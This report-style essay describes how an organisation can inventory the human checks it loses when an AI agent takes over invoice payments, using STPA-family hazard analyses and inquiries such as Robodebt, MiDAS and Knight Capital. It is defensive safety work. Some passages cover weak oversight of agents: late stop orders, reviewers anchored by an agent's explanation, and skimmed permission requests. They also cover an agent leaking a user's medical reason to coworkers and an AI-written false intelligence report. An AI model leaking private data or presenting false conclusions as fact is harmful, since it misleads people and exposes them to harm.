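Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) offer more prompts of this kind in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*. They take a dozen well-known causes of human error and look for an equivalent in AI agents. For instance, the equivalent of a person lacking knowledge is an agent lacking access to the right reference information. They argue that organisations should manage agents much as they manage fallible employees, by designing the system around them as well as trying to improve them.

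To list the removed checks, the company should go through each scenario a second time with the clerk in the agent's place. It should ask whether the clerk would have believed the same false email, and what would have corrected the belief. The odd greeting might have made the clerk suspicious, and the call would have shown that the email was false, provided the clerk used a number they already had and not the one in the email. The company should ask which number the clerk would have used, because a call to the thief's own number would have confirmed the false account.

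Someone who has worked at the desk should take part in the hazard analysis. Harrington (2025), in the MIT thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts without training in how people work with technology may miss important scenarios. Engineers often think they can spot these scenarios without training because they are human. To help, Harrington offers scenario templates based on research into human behaviour. A payments office is unlikely to have a specialist in this field, but the deputy who covered for the clerk may still work there and could take part.

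The false email and the missing pallet give the company two inventory entries:

| Field | Confirming a new account | Hearing about a short delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision point | A supplier asks the company to use new bank details | The clerk is about to pay for goods that the warehouse has signed for |
| Who acted | The clerk | The warehouse supervisor, who mentioned the problem, and the clerk, who held the payment |
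| Information | The email, memory of earlier emails, and the supplier's answer by telephone | A remark at coffee |
| What they checked | Whether the supplier owned the account | Whether everything on the signed note had arrived |
| Smallest error they would notice | Unknown, because the clerk can't say how odd an email had to be | Somewhere above €80, the amount the clerk would have let pass |
| What they would miss | A convincing email, if the clerk was busy and skipped the call | Any shortage while the clerk was on holiday, and most when the supervisor missed coffee |
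| What followed | A hold until the supplier confirmed | A hold until the goods came |
| Why people made the check | The clerk's habit | The two of them happened to take coffee together |
| What does it now | Nothing; the agent copies the new details into the file and pays | Nothing; the agent relies on the signed note |
| Hazard | H1 | H2 |
| Evidence | 312 holds on invoices with new bank details, and the clerk's own account; nobody has looked at the telephone records yet | The log for invoice 4417 and the clerk's own account; the supervisor has yet to confirm it |

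The hazard field, which the earlier form of the entry lacked, records the harm the check guarded against. A later reader can use it to judge whether a proposed replacement guards against the same harm.

### Hazard analyses of AI agents

Doshi and colleagues analyzed a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's coworkers. Each tool works as intended, but using them together causes harm. A human assistant would have left the reason out without needing a rule.

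The researchers derived two requirements from the losses. The agent must keep private information out of its emails unless the user allows it, and it must promptly tell all attendees when it changes an event. The researchers turned these requirements into precise rules that software outside the agent can enforce. They then built a mathematical model of the agent's tools and had a program search for sequences of steps that would break the rules. The program quickly found some without enforcement and none with it. These results are preliminary because the researchers tested a model of the system, not a working agent. The rules also protect only against losses that somebody thought to list.

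In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) compared STPA with two related methods on one scenario, in which an AI company's engineers use a coding agent that can change the company's software while a safety team oversees it. They based the scenario on public documents from several AI companies.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a written description of how a system should work and looks for missing parts. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes the work as a set of connected activities and asks how ordinary variation in each could combine to cause trouble, even if nothing fails. Each method found problems that the others did not:

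| Method | What Carlucci and colleagues found | What the invented company could look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STECA | Actions with nobody named to carry them out, rules with nobody named to keep them current, and authority to expand the agent's use with no matching authority to reduce it | A launch plan under which "someone" reviews flagged invoices, or a manager who can raise the agent's payment limit when nobody has the job of lowering it |
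| STPA | An order to stop the agent that comes too late, because the signal is delayed or the decision takes too long | A hold that reaches the bank after the money has gone |
| FRAM | Safeguards that all loosen gradually under the same pressures, and reviewers who read the agent's explanation before judging its work | A reviewer who sees "matches order" at the top of the screen and looks less closely at the invoice |

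STECA is probably the quickest method for a company that has a launch plan but no working agent yet. Carlucci and colleagues produced about 50 findings with it. They caution that a missing name in a public document doesn't mean that nobody does the job, but the invented company can ask whether someone does.

FRAM is more useful after launch, when it can help find checks that are gradually weakening. Suppose reviewers complain about false alarms, so the company flags fewer invoices. Meanwhile, the number of invoices grows and the reviewers get no more time. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they can eliminate a check without anyone deciding to remove it. FRAM can also detect a sudden change, such as when the company replaces the model behind the agent but keeps the old flagging settings.

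Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, though they ran all three in parallel. They also note that different analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. Their FRAM results are the least certain, because the method requires watching people work and they had only documents. They could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. The invented company is better placed, since it can send someone to sit with the reviewers.

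### Value and cost

The most detailed account of using STPA in an ordinary business comes from Google's reliability engineers, who try to prevent outages. In a USENIX article, they report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, with each analysis taking weeks of engineers' time. They also found that engineers often understood feedback paths less well than the paths that carry instructions.

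One of their examples resembles the clerk's Friday payments. A Google program reduces the computing quota of services that don't use all of it. In 2021, it received a figure that was far too low for an important service and scheduled a large cut. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but no system notified anyone, and the cut eventually caused a major outage. A delay lets people object only if they know what is about to happen, as the suppliers waiting for Friday's payments did.

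Google's engineers are enthusiastic about the method, but they don't report how many of the hundreds of scenarios would ever have caused an outage or what another method would have found. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop came, and most of those never tried the method on their own systems. People also found it hard to choose the right level of detail for the diagram. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two engineers describe how the company is adapting the method to make it more practical.

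The invented company's task is much smaller. Holthaus puts a typical Google diagram at 10 to 15 boxes, and describes one with four boxes that immediately showed a controller without the feedback it needed. A payments desk needs perhaps six boxes. Two instructions, each with four types of unsafe control action, give about eight unsafe control actions, and four kinds of scenario for each make 32 scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, the company would need eight hours, plus a day or two to draw the diagrams. The company would be sensible to pay someone with STPA experience to help with the first one.

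The usual alternative is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail and what would follow, and rates each failure by its likelihood and severity. Harrington calls it excellent for finding single faults that could bring down a whole system. At the invented company, it would find a scanner that reads €1,400 as €14,000. It would be less suited to the false email, because no component fails. In a version for people, the analyst asks what mistakes they could make at each step. That doesn't suit this inventory either, because the company needs to know which mistakes the clerk caught.

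Claims that STPA does better than FMEA need some caution. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time. They are promoting their own method, and for some comparisons they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Leveson also supervised Harrington's thesis. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA because of how it works, without trying it on their scenario. The argument about false emails holds without these comparisons, but the size of STPA's advantage is uncertain. FMEA also produces a ranking, whereas Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their hazards unranked for lack of data. A company that already uses FMEA on its payment system has no reason to discard the results.

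### Using AI models for the analysis

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 instructions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that language models can help because the method divides the work into small, well-defined tasks and leaves a record that people can check.

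Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system, along with losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. In two earlier studies, about half or less of such output was correct.

The 98% score for scenarios looks too generous. The researchers included hazards from other systems in the prompt, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about such hazards. One was about a satellite that could not collect scientific data, and the reviewers still marked it as correct and useful. The researchers acknowledge that the handbook may also have been in the model's training data. They asked for a fixed number of answers and scored only those, so we don't know what the model missed.

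Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe software that guards against omissions by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The average number of unsafe control actions per system still ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of that difference probably arose because each model first drew its own control structure, and a structure with more controllers and instructions has more slots. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and Tetteh and colleagues warn that tools of this kind can cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test.

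Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and would probably make fewer mistakes. But no model can account for the coffee break unless someone mentions it. The invented company should therefore draw the control structure itself, with the clerk's help, and then have a model fill in the table and suggest scenarios. Someone who knows the work can then review the scenarios and delete irrelevant details such as the satellites. That person should also check the slots marked "not applicable", because Tetteh and colleagues' software put that label on eight slots where the model's answer had been cut off.

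### Checks that people needed and checks they made

The main objection to using STPA is that it identifies the checks a company needs, which people may never have made. The analysis implies that someone should confirm every new bank account, but perhaps the clerk phoned only about the large ones and trusted the rest. If the company filled in its inventory from the diagram alone, it would list checks the clerk never made and wrongly conclude that the agent deployment had removed them.

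The objection is right, so the company should treat every result as unconfirmed until it has checked the log and asked the people involved. It should again ask about a real case, such as the last supplier that changed banks, because a clerk who is asked "Did you confirm that suppliers owned their new accounts?" will know which answer sounds better.

Some questions will show that nobody ever made the check. For example, the company may find that no one looked for employees changing account numbers in the supplier file. The company should fix that weakness, but the agent didn't cause it, so it belongs on a separate list.

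The records can't show what the clerk would have done in a situation that never arose. The company can put a simulated case to the clerk, as in the interview with the "Dear Valued Partner" email, and mark the entry as a prediction. If it can't reach the clerk, it should record only that the hazard exists and that nobody knows whether anyone guarded against it.

The company can also start from a habit and look for a missing hazard. Suppose it learns that the clerk always paid the small joinery firm first, and none of the three hazards explains why. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe control action with no matching hazard may mean a hazard is missing from the list, and the same is true of a habit with no obvious purpose. The clerk might explain that the firm nearly closed two winters ago, and that no one else nearby can repair the company's old window frames. The company would then add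 a hazard about suppliers it can't replace, and go back through the table to see what else the clerk was doing for those suppliers.

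## What past automation failures show about removed checks

The invented company had to imagine most of its hazards, but it can find others by reading about organisations that automated a process and regretted it. Press reports often leave the cause in dispute, as with the Amazon outages. Official inquiries are usually better evidence because they can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions.

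### How to read an inquiry report

The fullest record of an automation failure concerns Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automation to reclaim welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses and in 2023 published a report of over 990 pages. A reader interested in removed checks needs only the parts that explain who used to be able to stop a case, what they checked, how people discovered the checks were missing, and whether removing them caused the harm.

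An inquiry report usually describes the old process in a background chapter near the front. Details of what people checked tend to appear later, in the manuals and emails it quotes. Complaints, appeals and staff objections show how the missing check came to light.

It is harder to establish whether the removal mattered, because inquiries mostly examine who did wrong and seldom what would have happened if the staff had stayed. The reader has to look for figures from before and after the removal, or for similar cases that people did and did not check. Recommendations can mislead here because, like the results of a hazard analysis, they identify checks that were needed, and people may never have made those checks.

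### What Robodebt changed

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings themselves, and the department compared their reports with what employers had told the tax office. Employers often gave only a total for the year, so a mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported, or only that the two figures covered different periods.

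Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces the commission's overview, describes how compliance officers used to handle mismatches. Each year they selected about 20,000 of the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient for an explanation. If that didn't resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could demand money only after these steps.

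Sometimes officers couldn't get fortnightly figures and used an average instead, which is risky. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other 13. The year's earnings are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The student truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the average suggests A$1,000 of hidden income in each of those fortnights, a mistake that one call to the employer would clear up.

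Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It involved no AI model, and its central calculation was a division. The commission lists five differences from earlier practice:

1. The department treated the tax office's figure as the main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.
2. Recipients had to disprove the figure, whereas officers had previously investigated it.
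3. The system averaged income automatically whenever a recipient did not supply other information that the department accepted. Officers had averaged only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.
4. The department meant to handle most cases entirely online, with as little work by its own staff as possible.
5. It pursued several past years at once instead of reviewing one year at a time.

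### Turning the list into inventory entries

Not all of these five differences removed a human check. Going back several years, for example, didn't take anyone out of the process, but it made the recipients' new task harder because they might need payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

*Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, quotes many of the department's internal documents. These documents help to fill in the entries and also show a check that isn't on the list of five. Previously, the department could add a 10% penalty only after it had been in contact with the person.

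| Field | Opening the file | Asking the employer | Charging the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision point | The tax figure differs from the recipient's reports | The recipient can't explain the difference | The department has found a debt |
| Who acted | A compliance officer | A compliance officer | The department's staff |
| Information | The file and the recipient's explanation | Detailed pay records | Contact with the recipient |
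| What they checked | Whether the mismatch had an innocent cause | What the person earned, and when | Probably whether the person had a reasonable excuse |
| What followed | The officer accepted the explanation or went to the employer | The officer decided whether there was a debt | The department added 10% or did not |
| Why people made the check | Established practice | Written instructions to try every other means before using an annual figure | The published guide to social security law |
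| What did it under Robodebt | The recipient, if the letter arrived and they went online | The recipient, if they could get the records | An online question, or nothing if the recipient didn't respond |

Officers had also chosen which mismatches to pursue, a check that is easy to overlook because it happened before anyone opened a file. The new scheme set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year, roughly 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. Under the old process, officers would never have looked at most of these files.

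The scheme removed a check even from files that no officer would have opened. Before the scheme, the department didn't demand money over a mismatch until someone had investigated it, so an unopened file did no harm. This is another reason to start from the harm, as hazard analysis does, because a company that starts from the cases staff used to handle will miss the ones they left alone.

The invented company could make the same mistake. Suppose the clerk used to ask roughly 40 suppliers a year to return overpayments, after looking into each case. The company now lets the agent pursue all 2,000 mismatches in five years of accounts. The clerk no longer reviews those 40 or so cases a year, and the company also sends demands in many cases that the clerk would have dropped after a glance.

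### Checks that officials removed on purpose

Most of the checks that Robodebt removed were written down. The department's instructions let staff use an annual figure only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding a person's actual income. The instructions also included a warning that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for some people who had worked for part of the year. In June 2016, staff circulated this passage as support for the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found it difficult to see how anyone could read it that way.

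Officials also knew which step they wanted to drop. In April 2014, a director asked colleagues why the department needed further verification before it used data from a trusted source. In an email that November, an official proposed calculating debts automatically "without verification from employers". According to the email, the department received 260,000 matches for one financial year and had the staff to review about 30,000. At that rate, the 866,857 mismatches would have taken 29 years. The official also proposed keeping the old method for the highest-risk cases, so the weakest process would apply to the cases least likely to involve a large debt.

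Robodebt shows that writing a check down doesn't protect it, so the case is poor evidence that organisations lose checks because nobody knew about them. A company that finds a formal control on its list shouldn't assume that someone has considered what would happen without it.

Officers may also have made an implicit check by recognizing the same employer under different names. In March 2016, an official warned that recipients could incur extra debt if the system added an employer's figure to earnings already on file for that employer under another name. The investigators found no reply. After the launch, failures to match employers' names made the system count earnings twice. An officer reading the file would probably have noticed, without a rule, that a café and the company that owned it were the same employer. None of these reports establishes that officers used to catch this, so an inventory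 would list it as a question for them.

### Warnings before the launch

In late 2014, before the government approved the scheme, department staff tried averaging on past matches and found that it increased debts by 13.06%. The overall increase could be about 13% even if the method made no difference to most people and doubled the debts of a few.

Officials in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, concluded in November 2014 that the method did not comply with the law. They also pointed out that the other department had the power to ask employers for the information. They did not pass on these conclusions before Christmas. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said the way income was assessed would not change.

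The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department during the preparation of this proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. It also blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager, and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. These three causes could easily arise in a company where everyone is honest, so a launch plan that describes a change as the same process done faster is weak evidence that no check was removed.

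The 2015 pilots were a clearer warning because only about 40% of recipients made contact. The royal commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of its cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. This conclusion appears in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

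In the pilots, the department had in effect tested having recipients do the investigating instead of an officer, and this had failed. Most recipients never replied. Some had moved house, and those who wanted to telephone had trouble because the department had deliberately left the compliance division's number off the letters to push people online. The department launched the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

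A manager who had resisted the launch told the anti-corruption investigators that it went ahead while he was on leave, with many faults unresolved. He had also been a check. The invented company should find out who can delay a launch, and whether that person's deputy knows the reasons for a delay.

### How the gap came to light

Staff objected early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) mentions an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 because the proposal was going forward without testing. In January 2017, the department's secretary, its most senior official, told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. According to The Canberra Times, an employee named Taylor wrote back that the secretary was being misled.

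That same month, a whistleblower said the system's main errors were counting some income twice, including income that it should have left out, miscalculating what people had received, and charging the penalty when it shouldn't have. The whistleblower also said that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The department publicly dismissed these claims but brought back a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were right.

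The instruction not to look at earlier evidence matters to anyone who plans to keep a human reviewer, because officers still worked on these cases but couldn't use the information that had made their check useful. A diagram would still have shown a person at that step.

People outside the department noticed the gap too. In May 2016, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions wanted the department to obtain payslips in one case, in effect asking it to restore the old check. Officials discussed whether this was consistent with their policy and how to handle more such requests. In June, a different tribunal member upheld a debt based on averaging. In November, the department's lawyers recommended giving up a claim for A$2,495, partly because fighting it would cost more than the debt and partly because the hearing might raise questions about the process. Settling cases one at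 a time, even when it is sensible, keeps an organisation from learning what the cases have in common.

By then the department had moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Complaints to the Ombudsman about welfare debts and data matching almost tripled during December. On 7 January 2017, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, rang a senior official to ask how the process had worked in each period since before July 2015. He also asked which parts were now automatic, what recipients saw, and when the department checked with employers. The official could answer much of this but needed to confirm several points. Four months after the full launch, the minister was asking for the same before-and-after comparison that the invented company made with its two drawings.

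The department had divided annual incomes by 26 for decades, so in one sense it was right to keep insisting that its method had not changed. But it had changed how much it investigated first. An acting secretary with a background in property and procurement heard that the department had always done it this way, and asked what gave it the authority to. He later explained that he usually asked this when given that answer. It's a good habit, and it may come more easily to a newcomer than to someone who has worked on the process for years.

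### What Robodebt can prove

The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

The A$746 million doesn't measure how much the officers' checks would have saved, because the government refunded debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many of the debts were wrong or by how much. The number of cases had also grown enormously, so complaints would probably have increased even if officers had checked every file as carefully as before.

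Still, there is strong evidence that removing the check mattered. The missing step established what someone had earned in a given fortnight, which was the fact the law depended on. Without it, the department couldn't tell an overpaid recipient from the hypothetical student. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also reports that when experienced officers investigated first, averaging had apparently led to few overestimates and few if any complaints. That record may be incomplete, because people who received a wrong demand in those years may not have realised it was wrong.

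Keeping the officers may not have been the right remedy. They couldn't have reviewed 866,857 cases, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of them alone. The Royal Commission thought that the files officers had already reviewed probably contained most of the recoverable money. If so, the department had lost much less money to its staff shortage than you would expect from the number of unreviewed mismatches.

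The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff when the agency designs new programmes, and better ways for staff to give feedback. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time in front-line jobs. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists the first two as implemented. It lists as ongoing the recommendations for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

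Several people at the department already knew about the problems, though consultation would still have helped. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a later investigation found 97 breaches of the public service code by 12 current and former officials. The investigation also found that the former secretary had created a culture that prevented staff from properly raising problems. The invented company should therefore record each objection from the clerk or the reviewers, with the name of the person who must answer it and the date of the answer.

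### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's account of their work or earnings conflicted with other records, the system sent them questions, and it could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer in time. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. For almost two years, the system made many of these findings without any staff involvement.

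As in Australia, the designers had replaced an investigator with a letter. Staff had previously judged whether a conflict between records was fraud or a mistake, which requires some idea of what the person intended. Failing to answer a letter is poor evidence of intent, particularly when the person stopped using their online account after finding a job.

The state's own review, published in 2017, separated the fraud findings the agency had made by computer alone from those in which staff had played some part. It found that 85% of the 40,195 computer-only findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved staff.

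The staff probably don't account for all of the 41-percentage-point difference. The agency didn't assign cases at random, so people may have handled the ones with clearer evidence. But the comparison is better than anything available for Robodebt, and removing people probably made the findings much worse. The findings were also bad when people took part, so if the invented company restores a human step, it should not assume that the step works.

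### The second person in the test car

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The second operator's official work was largely to monitor the system and record what it did, which could look like clerical work that a better screen would make unnecessary. But whether or not the job description mentioned it, someone in the passenger seat would also have seen a colleague looking down at a phone, and many people would not pick up a phone with a colleague beside them.

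The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators. It found that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining one. Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing.

There is good evidence that Uber removed a useful check when it stopped using a second operator, but we can't know whether a second operator would have prevented this death. The car struck Herzberg at night, and both operators might have reacted too late. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the second operator wasn't the only safeguard missing.

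The same thing could happen in an office. If the invented company replaces two reviewers with one, it loses the second reviewer's judgement and any effect the two had on each other. The remaining reviewer may start approving invoices in batches, with no colleague at the next desk to notice.

### Knight Capital and the review that never existed

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. An instruction meant for the new software activated an obsolete program on that server, which kept sending orders to the stock market.

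The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in its 2013 order against Knight that no second technician had reviewed the installation, and that the firm had no written procedure requiring a review. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

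Nobody had removed these two checks, though people often cite the case as an example of what happens without human checks. The SEC's order doesn't describe an earlier period in which a second technician checked installations or someone read the emails each morning. An inventory of removed checks would therefore have missed both gaps. They belong on the separate list of weaknesses that the deployment didn't cause.

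Knight had also lost an automatic check years earlier. The obsolete program once depended on a function that counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped sending orders once the full amount had been traded. In 2005, Knight moved that function to another part of the system and did not retest the old program. A company deploying an agent should therefore ask about automatic checks as well as human ones. For example, its old payment system may have blocked invoices with duplicate numbers, and the agent may now pay through a connection that skips the block.

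### A warning that came in time

The most recent case is a near miss, and the evidence for it is thin. *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) summarises a September 2026 CNN story about an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already flying and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that an AI chatbot had written the report. The chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo.

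In Churchill's account, officials stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, so some check did work, although dangerously late. Yet Churchill, who writes for a company that runs AI agents, presents this as a failure with no check before the action, and writes that lawsuits and leaks caught all the errors in the article.

Churchill's summary doesn't establish whether the military had removed an analyst who would once have tested such a claim, so the case can't count as a removed check. It also doesn't explain what made the officials suspicious. They might have followed a rule to trace reports to their sources, or one person might have found the wording odd. The difference matters for an inventory because only the rule would reliably survive the next change of staff.

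Near misses are easier to investigate than disasters because the person who caught the problem is often still there and has no reason to hide what they did. Soon after each near miss, the invented company should ask the clerk about the payment that almost went out.

### Questions to ask about any workflow

These cases suggest some questions that interviews and diagrams could easily miss:

1. **What did somebody have to know before taking the harmful step, and does the agent have to know it too?** Australian officers needed evidence of fortnightly earnings. The clerk needed to know who owned a new bank account.
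2. **Which cases did people choose to leave alone?** If the agent now handles them, find out why nobody did before.
3. **When does the agent treat silence as agreement?** Suppose it emails a supplier to confirm new bank details and goes ahead if there is no objection within five days. A supplier who never sees the message has confirmed nothing.
4. **Which rule has stayed the same while the conditions for using it have changed?** The company may still pay any invoice that "matches the order", but the clerk used to ask the warehouse about some of them first.
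5. **Can the remaining reviewers see the original evidence and change the result?** If they can't, list their old check as removed.
6. **Who noticed when a colleague was careless?** Ask this whenever two people become one.
7. **Who reads the warnings?** Send a harmless test message and see whether anybody responds.
8. **Which automatic checks did the old system make?** The agent may bypass some of them.
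9. **Who objected to the change, and what answer did they get?** Include people who have since left or moved to another department.

The list is short because it comes from a handful of cases, none of which involved an agent paying invoices. It is most useful after the company has drawn its own diagrams and interviewed its staff, because people who start with a list of famous failures tend to look for those failures.

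### Hindsight and the missing successes

All of these accounts began with a failure or near miss. Nobody holds an inquiry when an organisation removes a useless approval and nothing happens, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often removing a check causes harm.

Finding a removed check in the history of a failure doesn't show that the removal caused it. If 90 out of every 100 automation projects removed some human check, about nine in ten failed projects would have a removed check in their past even if the removals never did any harm. To show that the removal mattered, investigators have to explain how the check would have stopped that particular failure, or compare similar cases with and without it. There is a good explanation of this kind for Robodebt and a rough comparison for Michigan.

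Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The tribunal member who wanted payslips now seems obviously right, but a colleague upheld averaging a few weeks later. In its first internal report on appeals, in November 2016, the department noted a pattern but did not consider it worrying. Large organisations receive many warnings, and an inquiry has little reason to collect the ones that turned out to be wrong.

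One way to allow for this is to read only the documents written before the failure and ask what a sensible manager should have done with them. Robodebt still looks bad by that standard. The policy officials objected in 2014, and the pilots' low response rate was known in 2015. Knight's 97 emails are a harder case because they arrived on the morning of the failure, and staff who didn't normally read such messages had little reason to think these were different.

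An inquiry's findings also depend on its terms of reference. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was deciding whether six people had acted corruptly, so it had no reason to ask compliance officers what they used to notice in a file. Automation may therefore have removed more implicit checks than these reports describe.

The invented company can correct some of this bias by studying its own changes that went well. Perhaps it stopped requiring a second signature on invoices below €500 six years ago and has noticed no trouble since. It should ask what the second signer used to catch, whether someone else catches it now, and whether anyone has looked for losses. The check may have done nothing, or the company may have been overpaying by small amounts for six years.

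## Measuring what each human check caught

The second signature that the invented company dropped six years ago may have caught nothing, and the same could be true of any decision point in the inventory. Each entry records what somebody looked for, often in their own words, but not whether they would have noticed it. Unless the company finds out which checks worked, it may spend money replacing some that never did.

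### Approvals that check nothing

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, after three people had approved the payment. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling, staff had to enter the interest payment as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry and a senior manager gave final approval. Both believed that one field was enough, although the bank's manual said to fill in all three. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

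The second and third approvals didn't catch the error because all three people had the same false belief. The court had no reason to count the errors this procedure had stopped on other days, so the case doesn't show that the procedure was worthless in general. The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court set aside Furman's ruling, which had let the lenders keep about $500 million they had refused to return.

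Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a medicine. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the checks, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, calls the second signature "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

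A human check may catch no errors because the reviewer isn't looking or because there are none to find, and the signatures look the same either way. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns against confusing the two when reviewers approve most of an AI system's output unchanged. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they override the system, and how many planted errors they detect.

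### Evidence in the records

The payment system shows that the team leader refused 18 of last year's 1,200 large invoices. The company should find out what happened to each one. If the supplier withdrew or corrected the invoice, the team leader had caught a problem. If the company later paid the same amount, the refusal may have been a false alarm, or the team leader may have needed an answer from the buyer first. The company should also check whether anyone overrode the refusals. If a director approved half of the refused invoices anyway, the team leader could recognise bad invoices but could not always stop the company from paying them.

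The log may also show how long each approval took. Comparing these times across different kinds of invoice is more useful than looking at each time alone. If the team leader spent ten seconds on regular monthly bills and three minutes on bills from new suppliers, they were probably reading the invoices. Sixty approvals in five minutes leave five seconds for each invoice, which is too short to open the order and the delivery note, but someone who knows a supplier well may need only five seconds to see that a bill is normal. A reviewer who seems to spend an hour on an invoice may have been away from their desk.

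Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about the permission requests that AI agents send before acting. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents probably overstated their care a little. In a separate interview, one practitioner admitted to reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

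The company can look for errors that the team leader missed in refunds, credit notes and audit findings. Suppose it finds six overpayments on invoices that the team leader approved. If all 18 refusals were correct, the team leader caught at most 18 of 24 bad invoices, or 75%. The true share could be lower because some errors are never found. Suppliers have less reason to complain about overpayments than about underpayments.

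### How to plant errors in live work

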